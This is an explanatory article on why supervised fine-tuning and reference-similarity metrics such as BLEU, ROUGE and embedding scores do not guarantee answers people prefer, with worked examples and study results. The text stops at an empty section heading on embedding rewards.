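# Why supervised fine-tuning on human reference answers does not guarantee answers that people prefer

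## What does supervised fine-tuning optimise, and what does "preferred" mean?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage in training large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It takes a model that can already continue a piece of text and trains it further to imitate examples of good answers, many of them written by people. The resulting model often gives answers that people like, but the training does not guarantee it. To see why, we need to know exactly what SFT rewards and how researchers measure what people prefer.

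A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns these probabilities from a huge body of text, most of it from the web. A pretrained model is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions. For example, it may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training).

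Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses examples that each pair a prompt (a question or instruction) with a reference answer, also called a demonstration. It trains the model to reproduce the reference answer.

### Where SFT comes in training

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the conventional order as pretraining, midtraining, SFT and then reinforcement learning. Midtraining continues pretraining on more carefully chosen text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

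Lambert traces how the stages after pretraining have changed. OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe of 2022 began with SFT on about 10,000 examples, mostly from human writers. OpenAI then collected comparisons between answers to 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer. Finally, it used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on 31,000 prompts to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. Other language models wrote most of Tülu 3's SFT examples, so "human reference answers" no longer accurately describes every SFT dataset.

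Recipes have since diverged. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, went through SFT twice, with a large round of reinforcement learning in between. Several 2026 recipes start with general SFT, then train separate specialist models for different domains, and finally use all the specialists to teach a single model. In each recipe, developers apply SFT early and then train the model on its own answers.

### What the loss rewards

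Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_T)$ for the tokens of the reference answer, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. The SFT loss on this example is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

At each position, the model takes in the prompt and the reference tokens so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the token that comes next in the reference. It adds up these values over the whole answer and adjusts $\theta$ slightly to make the sum smaller. Lambert points out that this is the same loss as in pretraining, except that the program leaves the prompt tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to predict answers and not questions.

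Suppose a reference answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product, 0.36, is the likelihood of the answer, and the loss is $-\ln 0.36$, or about 1.02. The average loss per token is 0.34, and its exponential, about 1.41, is the perplexity. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

The loss at each position depends only on the probability the model gives the reference token. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes this as a target distribution that assigns probability 1 to the reference token and 0 to every other token in the vocabulary, so a good synonym and a factual error both have a target of 0.

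Over many examples the loss has a second reading. People would answer the same prompt in different ways; let $\mu(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a human writer gives answer $y$. Then the average loss over human answers splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H\big(\mu(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

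The first term is the entropy of the human answers, which measures how varied they are. It does not depend on the model, so training cannot change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human distribution to the model's,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x) \log \frac{\mu(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)},$$

which, as *Logits-Based Finetuning* (2025) notes, is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Minimising the SFT loss is therefore the same as minimising this divergence. Song and colleagues make the point by saying that the two differ by a constant and so have the same gradient, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same split.

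Suppose 70% of people answer a question with "Paris." and 30% with "The capital is Paris." The entropy of these answers is about 0.611 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A model that gives each answer a probability of one half has an average loss of 0.693, and the difference, 0.082, is the KL divergence. A model that matches the 70/30 split has a loss of 0.611, the lowest possible. These numbers would be the same even if every reader preferred the second answer.

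*Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the divergence, taken in this direction, grows without limit as the model's probability for some group of human answers falls to zero. SFT therefore pushes a model to keep some probability on everything the writers wrote. In practice, a dataset often holds only one answer to each prompt, so training uses a sparse sample of $\mu$.

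### Three meanings of "close to the reference"

Researchers describe a model as close to reference answers in at least three senses, and a model can improve in one without improving in the others. Likelihood, the quantity in the SFT loss, is the probability the model assigns to a reference answer, and computing it does not require the model to write anything. Word overlap and embedding similarity compare a finished candidate answer with a reference.

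The best-known measure of word overlap is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. It counts n-grams, runs of $n$ consecutive words. The precision $p_n$ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, with a cap so that repeating a word does not earn extra credit. Papineni (2002) describes BLEU as the geometric average of these precisions for $n$ from 1 to 4, times a length penalty. In the notation of Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*,

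$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\Big),$$

where the weights $w_n$ are normally equal. The brevity penalty BP is 1 if the candidate is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is $\exp(1 - r/c)$, where $c$ is the length of the candidate and $r$ that of the reference.

BLEU measures how much of the candidate appears in the reference. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced ROUGE, a family of scores for summaries. These scores mostly measure how much of the reference appears in the candidate. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate contains. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them.

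*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which such counts rank two candidates in the wrong order. The reference is "people like foreign cars". The candidate "consumers prefer imported cars" means almost the same thing, but its ROUGE-1 recall is only 0.25 because "cars" is the one word it shares with the reference. "People like visiting places abroad" has a recall of 0.5 because it shares the phrase "people like", even though it is about travel. BLEU also scores the travel sentence higher.

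Embedding similarity is meant to compare meanings. An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that a neural network computes for a piece of text, and texts with related meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The simplest method computes one vector for each whole answer and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, $\cos(u, v) = u \cdot v \,/\, (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

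BERTScore does this token by token. It computes a vector for every token in its context and pairs each reference token with the candidate token whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to its own. The average of these similarities is the recall, $R$. Matching each candidate token to a reference token in the same way gives the precision, $P$, and the usual score is $F = 2PR/(P+R)$. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems and found that it tracked human judgments better than existing measures did. In those tasks, the source sentence or picture largely determines what a correct output must convey, much more than a request for advice or a story does.

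It is common to describe SFT as training a model to produce answers similar to the references. Strictly speaking, that is wrong. Standard SFT never has the model write an answer, so there is nothing for it to compare with the reference. It only raises the probability of the reference itself. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both methods, rewrite the SFT gradient in a way that brings this out. It equals the gradient of a reinforcement learning scheme in which the model draws its own answer and receives a reward only if that answer is identical to the reference, token for token. An answer that differs by one word earns nothing. (Similar answers usually become more probable as well, because the same parameters produce them, but that is a side effect of how the model generalises.)

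SFT differs from reinforcement learning in who wrote the answers and whether anyone checked them before the model trained on them, not in the logarithm. Song and colleagues show that some forms of reinforcement learning also amount to maximising likelihood, with the model's own successful answers as the targets.

Developers compute similarity scores on finished answers, either to evaluate a model or to reward it during training. To evaluate a trained model, they have it answer new prompts and report its ROUGE or BLEU against the references. Chang and colleagues instead used BLEU as a reward. They had a model write several answers to each prompt, scored each answer against a reference, and used reinforcement learning to make the higher-scoring answers more probable. That procedure trains a model towards resemblance, so its results are evidence about resemblance, not about SFT.

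### How researchers measure preference

In this field, a preference is a judge's recorded choice of the better of two answers to a prompt. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) defines this formally using a distribution of prompts $p(x)$, two sources of answers, and a probability $p(\ell = 1 \mid x, y_0, y)$ that the judge picks $y$ over $y_0$. Researchers choose the prompts and the sources. The probability comes from the judges, and different judges or instructions would give a different probability for the same pair of answers.

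The win rate of a system is its average chance of being picked against a fixed opponent, the anchor:

$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[\,p(\ell = 1 \mid x, y_0, y)\,\big],$$

where $y$ comes from the system and $y_0$ from the anchor. Zhang and Ranganath argue that preference data supports no other kind of evaluation. They impose two conditions. If there is only one prompt and one answer on each side, the score must rise with the probability that the judge picks the system's answer. And each comparison must count in proportion to how often the prompt and the two answers occur. They prove that only the win rate, or a version of it that first stretches the probabilities by some increasing function, satisfies both. Likelihood and BLEU do not enter into it at all, since neither depends on what a judge would choose.

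A win rate depends on how answers are judged and how ties are counted. *LRHP* (2024) used GPT-4, a language model, as the judge and allowed ties. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because judges can favour an answer for its position. With 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, the win rate is 50% if ties count as no win, 60% if each counts as half a win, and 62.5% if they are excluded.

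Judges also disagree with one another. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts, gave them detailed instructions and checked their work throughout. On a subset of the comparisons, these labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. If each judge independently matched a shared verdict on 84% of pairs, two judges would agree on about 73%. So "people prefer answer A" nearly always means that most judges prefer it most of the time.

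### The claim

If a model assigns a higher likelihood to human reference answers, or its own answers score as more similar to them, judges will not necessarily pick its answers more often over another system's answers to the same prompts.

Stiennon and colleagues were early to describe a misalignment between "maximizing the likelihood of human-written text" and what they cared about, "generating high-quality outputs as determined by humans". They called ROUGE and the prediction of reference summaries "rough proxies" for quality. Their own measure was the share of a model's summaries that people preferred to the human-written reference for the same post, which makes the reference a point of comparison rather than a target to reproduce.

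An answer's closeness to reference answers is clearly related to whether people prefer it, but does not guarantee that they will. On about 900 pairs of chatbot answers that users had compared, Chang and colleagues found that users preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score 74.2% of the time, when BLEU was calculated against five references from language models. Always choosing the longer answer matched users' preferences 65.1% of the time, and the better of two strong reward models matched them 77.6% of the time. BLEU disagreed with users in about a quarter of cases, though some of those disagreements must come from pairs on which users would also have disagreed with one another.

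Likelihood determines the win rate in one case. If the KL divergence were zero, the model's answers would follow the same distribution as the human ones, and its win rate against newly written human answers would be exactly 50%, counting ties as half. The model would then do no better than the people who wrote its references, and it could still lose to a system whose answers are very different from theirs.

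## How can an answer match the reference closely and still be worse?

Take a constructed example. Someone asks a chatbot, "Can I take ibuprofen? I'm on warfarin." Warfarin is a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen with it makes serious bleeding more likely. The reference answer is "You should not take ibuprofen while you are on warfarin", which has 10 words. Here are two candidates:

- Answer A: "You should take ibuprofen while you are on warfarin."
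- Answer B: "Avoid that combination, because it makes serious bleeding more likely; ask a pharmacist about paracetamol instead."

Almost any reader would choose B, because it gives the right advice, explains why and suggests what to do next, while following A could put the asker in hospital.

Word overlap ranks them the other way round. All 9 words of A occur in the reference, so its precision is 9/9, and it contains 9 of the reference's 10 words, so its recall is 9/10. Researchers often report ROUGE as an F1 score, which combines the two in the same way as BERTScore does:

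$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.9}{1 + 0.9} = \frac{18}{19} \approx 0.95.$$

The shared words come in the same order, so ROUGE-L is also 0.95. BLEU is stricter because it is computed from runs of up to four words. The precisions for runs of one to four words are 9/9, 7/8, 5/7 and 4/6, and the brevity penalty is $\exp(1 - 10/9) \approx 0.89$, so BLEU is about 0.72. Answer B shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0 on all these measures.

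The scores go wrong because they count every word equally. If A had kept "not" and dropped the second "you" instead, it would have been clumsy but safe, with the same ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores. *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) criticizes BLEU for the same reason, since leaving out a word that carries the meaning lowers the score no more than leaving out a function word such as "the".

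### What an embedding score changes

Answer B would do better on an embedding score, because B and the reference are both about drugs that should not be taken together, so their vectors would probably point in roughly similar directions even without a shared word. But Answer A would still get a very high score too.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested how embedding models treat negation. In one example, Cao used nine models to compare the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a negated version of it and with the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". People had rated the paraphrase as almost equivalent to the headline, at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight models gave the negated version a higher cosine similarity to the headline than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both 0.95. The largest gap was between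 0.94 for the negated version and 0.82 for the paraphrase.

Embeddings usually do better than this on close paraphrases. Cao repeated the test on a large set of English sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, using a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. When the rating was above 0.8, the first sentence was closer to the second than to its own negation in 77.25% of cases. When the rating was between 0.6 and 0.8, meaning the sentences roughly agreed but differed in some details, the negation was closer in 51.57% of cases. Answer B belongs in the 0.6 to 0.8 group at best, since it names neither drug and adds a reason and an alternative. So an embedding score would have at least an even chance of ranking "take ibuprofen" above the advice to avoid it.

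The vectors do contain the information that cosine misses. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) reports a test that detected negation from the embeddings of BERT, an early language model, with 99% accuracy. Using just 11 dimensions preserved 95% of that accuracy. But cosine adds up one product for every dimension, so a few dimensions cannot change the total much. In a simplified example, two vectors with 768 entries of equal size that differ only in the sign of 11 entries have a cosine of $1 - 22/768$, or about 0.97. Cao improved how embedding models handle negation, without retraining them, by giving more weight to the dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations.

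Writers usually reverse a statement by adding or swapping one word, but they replace most of the words when they restate it faithfully in fresh language. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) measured word overlap, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that occur in either, and found about 0.72 for natural reversals and 0.06 for full rewrites. In all 180 direct comparisons, the reversal moved the embedding less than the rewrite did. In a factorial test designed to separate the effect of meaning from that of wording, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Embeddings therefore register a reversal, but a difference in wording can easily outweigh the change in meaning. In the ibuprofen example, A's word overlap with the reference is 0.89 and B's is 0.

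BERTScore has a similar problem. It compares texts token by token, and nine of the ten words in the ibuprofen reference have a near-identical match in Answer A. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes earlier tests in which BERTScore gave high similarity to negated sentences. In one test, researchers damaged sentences step by step, and scores fell for other kinds of damage but stayed relatively high for negation.

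Swapping who did what to whom also changes the meaning while keeping the words. "Anna owes Ben money" and "Ben owes Anna money" contain the same words, so their ROUGE-1 is 1. ROUGE-L accounts for word order and falls to 0.5, but for the same swap in a 40-word summary it would still be about 0.95. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on summaries of Reddit posts with the participants' roles reversed. The larger model preferred the original summary about 97% of the time. A reward model can do this because it takes the post and the summary as input and needs no reference.

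### Ways to be close and unhelpful

Real summaries also contain one-word errors that reverse the meaning. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve existing summaries with as few changes as possible. One summary described a crush on a girl and then said "I don't like her", so the labeller changed "don't" to "still". Edits this small can barely change a summary's word overlap with a reference, but other labellers, who did not know which version had been edited, preferred the edited summaries about 84% of the time.

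A wrong detail can harm a summary as much as a reversal. In one Reddit post, a person with two jobs forgot to give one boss the schedule from the other job, and so got no shifts that week. A supervised model's summary described the person as "scheduled for the wrong week" and was rated 3 out of 7 overall. Its ROUGE-1 F1 against the 33-word reference, counted by hand, is 0.37. Replacing the false clause with "so I was not scheduled this week" would raise the score only to 0.41.

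An answer can also leave out the part the asker needed. Callison-Burch and colleagues compare two machine translations of an Arabic sentence about Kharazi, an Iranian official. According to the reference, he would boycott a conference because Jordan's king had accused Iran of meddling in Iraq. One translation omits the boycott, while the other says that he "will not attend". The translation with the omission shares 27 single words, 20 two-word sequences, 15 three-word sequences and 10 four-word sequences with the reference. The other shares 24, 19, 15 and 12. Two judges rated how much of the reference's meaning each translation conveyed, on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave 3 and 2 to the translation with the omission and 5 and 4 to the other. BLEU doesn't account for synonyms, so it gave "will not attend" no credit for matching "would boycott" in meaning.

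An answer can also be accurate but too generic. For the post about the two jobs, a model with no fine-tuning wrote, "I royally screwed up and I don't know what to do." It got 7 out of 7 for accuracy but 2 overall, because it would fit thousands of other posts. Here ROUGE-1 ranks the summaries in the same order as the overall ratings. The generic summary scored 0.23 and was rated 2, the one with the wrong week scored 0.37 and was rated 3, and one from a model trained on human feedback scored 0.45 and was rated 5.

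Precision alone would rank a worse summary above a better one. The title of the post, "Screwed up with boss... what should I do?", was also rated 2 overall when used as a summary, but 6 of its 8 words are in the reference. This gives it a precision of 0.75, compared with 0.45 for the summary rated 5. BLEU's brevity penalty would cut the title's score to about 4% of what it would otherwise be, but it would not affect a generic answer as long as the reference.

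Finally, a candidate can match more of the reference by copying an error in it. In another post, a young man asks how to tell whether a girl he has taken out sees him as a boyfriend, after she turned her cheek when he tried to kiss her. The human summary says that "feelings were obviously mutual", and it got 4 out of 7 for accuracy. Two summaries from feedback-trained models reported his doubts instead, and both got 7. A summary that repeated the false claim would match four more words of the reference than one that left it out.

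### How many word orders earn the same BLEU

Callison-Burch and colleagues found a way to count some of the texts that receive the same BLEU score. They used a machine translation of 18 tokens, including punctuation marks, that began "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". Of its 17 bigrams (pairs of neighbouring tokens), 10 match a bigram in one of four reference translations.

Cutting the sentence at each of the 7 bigrams that do not match leaves 8 pieces, including "appeared calm", "he was" and "to the American plane". Every matching run of words lies inside one of these pieces, because a longer run can match only if all the bigrams in it match. Someone could therefore put the pieces in any order without losing a match. The brevity penalty would not change either, because the length stays the same.

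In general, a text of $k$ tokens with $b$ matching bigrams has $k - 1 - b$ cuts and so $k - b$ pieces, which can go in

$$(k - b)!$$

different orders. Here that is $8! = 40{,}320$. One of them starts "which will he was, when taken appeared calm", and its BLEU is no lower than the original's. (An order may even score higher if it creates a new match by accident.) For some sentences from one of the best systems in a 2005 evaluation, the number of orders was above $10^{73}$, which takes about 55 pieces.

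The formula counts only rearrangements of the same words. A word that matches nothing in the references can also be swapped for any other unmatched word without lowering the score. Callison-Burch and colleagues note that "black" and "helicopters" could replace "when" and "taken" in their example this way.

This argument is weaker for answers close to the reference, because the number of possible orders shrinks quickly as a text approaches it. Answer A in the ibuprofen example has 9 words and 7 matching bigrams, so only $2! = 2$ orders are possible, yet it is the dangerous answer. A modern language model also writes fluent sentences and would hardly ever produce the scrambled versions. The argument is stronger for open-ended questions, where even good answers share few bigrams with a reference. A 200-word answer with 60 matching bigrams has 140 pieces, and BLEU does not constrain how they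 fit together.

### How often scores agree with people

The examples and the counting argument show that a similarity score can fail. Researchers measure how often it fails by comparing scores with human judgments of ordinary answers.

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) used ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Each article had one human-written summary and four from different systems, and five crowdworkers rated every summary. The paper tested several measures of similarity to the human-written summary, and all of them correlated weakly with the ratings. The correlation was about 0.26 to 0.32 for versions of ROUGE and BLEU and 0.31 to 0.34 for the cosine of two kinds of embedding. If scores and ratings are roughly normally distributed with correlation $r$, the higher-rated summary also has the higher similarity score in a share $\tfrac{1}{2}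 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$ of pairs, which is about 60% for $r = 0.3$.

Böhm and colleagues also tested whether the scores could be used to pick out good summaries. They counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and was among the two highest of the five for its article. Of the summaries picked this way, 39% to 44% were good. Ignoring ties, at most two in five summaries can be good by this definition, so picking at random would be right up to 40% of the time.

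ROUGE is much better at ranking whole systems than at judging individual summaries, as Böhm and colleagues acknowledge, because averaging over many documents cancels random errors. Suppose a metric gives the better system's summary the higher score on 57% of documents, and its errors are independent. Over 500 documents, there is a more than 99% chance that the better system will score higher on most of them, even though the scores on any one document are weak evidence of which summary is better.

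Averaging does not cancel errors that are all in the same direction. Callison-Burch and colleagues report that in the 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, the entry that judges ranked first out of seven was sixth by BLEU. English speakers had helped produce that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six were fully automatic, similar in design and trained on the same parallel texts, and most had been tuned to raise BLEU. Among those six, BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation ($R^2$) in judges' ratings of how much meaning the translations conveyed. With the human-assisted entry included, it accounted for 14%. Seven entries is a small sample, but the result suggests that BLEU is more reliable for comparing systems that translate in similar ways.

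Stiennon and colleagues tested a harder problem, choosing between two summaries of the same post from the same model. They used the same model so that a score could not do well just by giving higher values to the better model's summaries. The table gives the agreement rates for two supervised models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and for a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback.

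| Method of choosing | 1.3B supervised | 6.7B supervised | 6.7B trained on feedback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Another labeller | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Reward model (6.7B) | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Higher ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Longer summary | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Higher log probability (6.7B supervised model) | 61.9% | 54.3% | 47.3% |

When comparing the supervised models' summaries, labellers preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. Choosing by ROUGE was no better than always choosing the longer summary on the larger model's outputs, and no better than chance on the feedback-trained model's.

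Disagreement among labellers explains only part of ROUGE's low agreement with them. Labellers agree with each other on 70.8% of pairs, and ROUGE agrees with them on 56.9%. If errors are independent, each labeller matches a shared underlying verdict on about 82% of pairs, and ROUGE matches it on only about 61%. Labellers agreed with each other less on the feedback-trained model's summaries, probably because these were closer in quality, but the reward model still agreed with labellers 62% of the time.

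Log probability, the logarithm of the likelihood, matched labellers' preferences less than half the time on the feedback-trained model's summaries. Length is one likely reason. Each extra token multiplies the likelihood by a number below 1, so longer summaries tend to have lower likelihoods. On the larger supervised model's summaries, the longer one had the higher log probability in only about 26% of pairs, while labellers slightly preferred longer summaries.

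These results fit the usual view in the field that scores based on references "correlate poorly with human preferences on long-form outputs" (*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, 2025). But Chang and colleagues got results much more favourable to BLEU on 889 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two chatbots and choose the better answer. With five references, BLEU agreed with users 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer.

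The paper gives two different figures for the larger of the two reward models, which has 27 billion parameters. The introduction reports 75.6%, and the section on the experiment reports 77.6%. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 76.7%. With 889 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so BLEU was close to the reward models whichever figure is right. ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score did better than either alone, which suggests that they make different mistakes.

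### Why BLEU did so much better in one study

The quality of the references is part of the explanation. Chatbot Arena has no reference answers, so Chang and colleagues had language models write them. A single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave over 72% agreement. One from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, gave 60.9%, which is worse than always choosing the longer answer. Using five strong references instead of one added at most about 2 points, so the choice of model mattered more than the number of references.

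Comparing answers with a strong reference can show which one is better. One user asked for the world's population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The reference had a heading for each language and gave the correct figure, 6.1 billion. One chatbot's answer included the same language labels and figure, and had a BLEU score of 0.18. The other answer gave several wrong figures and scored 0.10. In another example, the user asked for a reply in JSON, a structured data format, and the answer in that format scored higher because the reference also used it. The method worked poorly for maths and reasoning, probably because people can write the same result in many ways.

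Stiennon and colleagues had one reference per post, the summary its author had added on Reddit. That summary was written for other readers and could be vague or wrong, as with the "obviously mutual" feelings. Böhm and colleagues also had one human-written summary per article.

The pairs were also easier to judge. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different chatbots, and one may be far better than the other. Chang and colleagues also removed every pair that users had called a tie, which eliminated many close calls. A crude score can distinguish an answer that follows the instructions from one that does not. Two answers from the same model tend to be more alike, and the difference in quality may lie in a detail that hardly affects word overlap. BLEU must still carry some signal for such pairs, because Chang and colleagues later improved models by using it as a reward.

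Length also gave BLEU an advantage that ROUGE lacked on Reddit. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human summaries had 24 to 48 tokens and aimed for model summaries of fewer than 48, which left little room for length to matter. In Chatbot Arena, users preferred longer answers often enough that length alone gave 65% agreement. Claude's references were about 1.6 times as long as the answers, so BLEU's brevity penalty also favored longer answers. Against a 160-word reference, the penalty multiplies a 100-word answer's score by 0.55 and a 140-word answer's by 0.87. Length doesn't fully explain BLEU's agreement with users, though, because neither the brevity penalty nor the n-gram precision reached high agreement alone. References that were too long also lowered agreement, which fell to 69.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro's references, which were 4.5 times as long as the answers.

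None of these studies varied the references, the pairs and the lengths separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Böhm and colleagues had five sources of summaries for every article, yet their correlations imply only about 60% agreement on pairs, which suggests that comparing different systems is not enough by itself to produce high agreement.

Adding references would not fix the ibuprofen example. For each n-gram, BLEU uses the highest count found in any reference, so an additional reference can add matches but cannot remove any. Suppose the second reference is "Avoid ibuprofen, because with warfarin it makes bleeding more likely". Now 7 of Answer B's 16 words match, up from none. But Answer A, which reverses the instruction, keeps every match it had, and its BLEU is still 0.72. Such errors may have had little effect on BLEU's performance in Chatbot Arena, because those chatbots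 wrote their answers without seeing the references, so near copies with one crucial word missing were probably rare.

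## What happens when a model is trained to resemble the reference more?

Researchers have also trained models to raise similarity scores. In the last section, the scores were only used to rank answers that hadn't been written with them in mind. Training on the score tests the claim more directly, because if people valued resemblance to a reference for its own sake, they would like a model's answers better once it learned to resemble references more closely.

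### How a similarity score becomes a reward

The reward is the similarity between an answer $y$ that the model writes and the reference $y^*$. Reinforcement learning looks for the model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\mathrm{sim}(y, y^*)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model at the start and $\beta$ is a small number. The second term discourages the model from drifting too far from where it began. Whereas SFT in effect rewards only an exact copy of the reference, a similarity reward gives partial credit, so the model can earn it in its own words. A simpler method, best-of-n, involves no training at all: the model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score.

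The recent experiments with BLEU use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose four answers have BLEU scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 0.200, 0.201, 0.201 and 0.202 would produce the same advantages, so a trivial difference in overlap can affect training as much as a large one.

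The reward therefore affects training only through comparisons between answers from the same model to the same prompt. Similarity scores handle these comparisons badly, and ROUGE agreed with labellers only about 57% of the time on pairs like these. A weak signal can still improve a model, because training adds up many thousands of comparisons. As in rankings of whole systems, random errors tend to cancel, but a consistent bias, such as one towards a certain length, does not.

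### Early results with BLEU and ROUGE

Translation researchers were tuning systems to raise BLEU by the early 2000s, and later work used BLEU and ROUGE as rewards in reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues report that training in this work was often unstable and that output quality often fell.

Böhm and colleagues trained one summarisation system on a reward learned from human ratings and another to raise ROUGE, and people preferred the first system's summaries. Stiennon and colleagues also found that people judged summaries of Reddit posts to be better when they were optimised for the study's reward model than when they were optimised for ROUGE.

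In both results, ROUGE did worse than a reward learned from human judgments, but this alone doesn't show that training on ROUGE makes summaries worse than SFT does. An advantage of these results over most of the later work is that people judged the summaries.

### BLEU as a reward for a modern model

In 2025, Chang and colleagues revisited BLEU with much stronger language models. They had each model answer 50,000 prompts, most of them related to writing, and kept the 5,000 on which that model's answers had the lowest BLEU against the references. They used these prompts to compare SFT with two kinds of reinforcement learning, one with BLEU as the reward and one with a reward model of 8 billion parameters.

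The table shows averages over four benchmarks of questions and instructions, with the language model gpt-4.1-mini as the judge. The Llama model had already gone through SFT on all 50,000 examples because, without it, the model followed instructions too poorly for reinforcement learning to work well.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
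| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

The random rewards serve as a control, because earlier research had found that Qwen models could improve at maths even when the rewards were random. A gain from BLEU might therefore have had nothing to do with BLEU. Here random rewards barely changed the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so BLEU must have carried information about which answers were better.

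On the Qwen models, whether the BLEU reward beats SFT depends on how long SFT runs. Reinforcement learning took 1,250 steps to go through the prompts once, because each prompt needed eight answers, while one pass of SFT took about 156. When Chang and colleagues ran SFT for 1,250 steps, it overtook the BLEU reward on both Qwen models. On Llama, SFT was already ahead after one pass, and the longer run lowered its average to about the same level as the BLEU reward's. As they point out, neither comparison is strictly fair, because SFT trains on each reference about eight times when the steps are equal and gets far fewer updates when the passes are equal.

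Training on BLEU didn't make the models simply copy the references. On two sets of questions, the larger Qwen model's answers scored higher for factual accuracy than those of the SFT model and the version trained with a reward model. On a third set, the BLEU and reward-model versions scored level. These scores come from an automatic measure that checks individual claims against web searches, so an answer can score well without answering the question. After BLEU training, the larger model also began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the smaller one 52%, although fewer than 1% of the references began with that word. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a slight tendency that Qwen already had. The models trained with the reward model had a similar habit of beginning with "Sure!".

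### Embedding similarity as a reward

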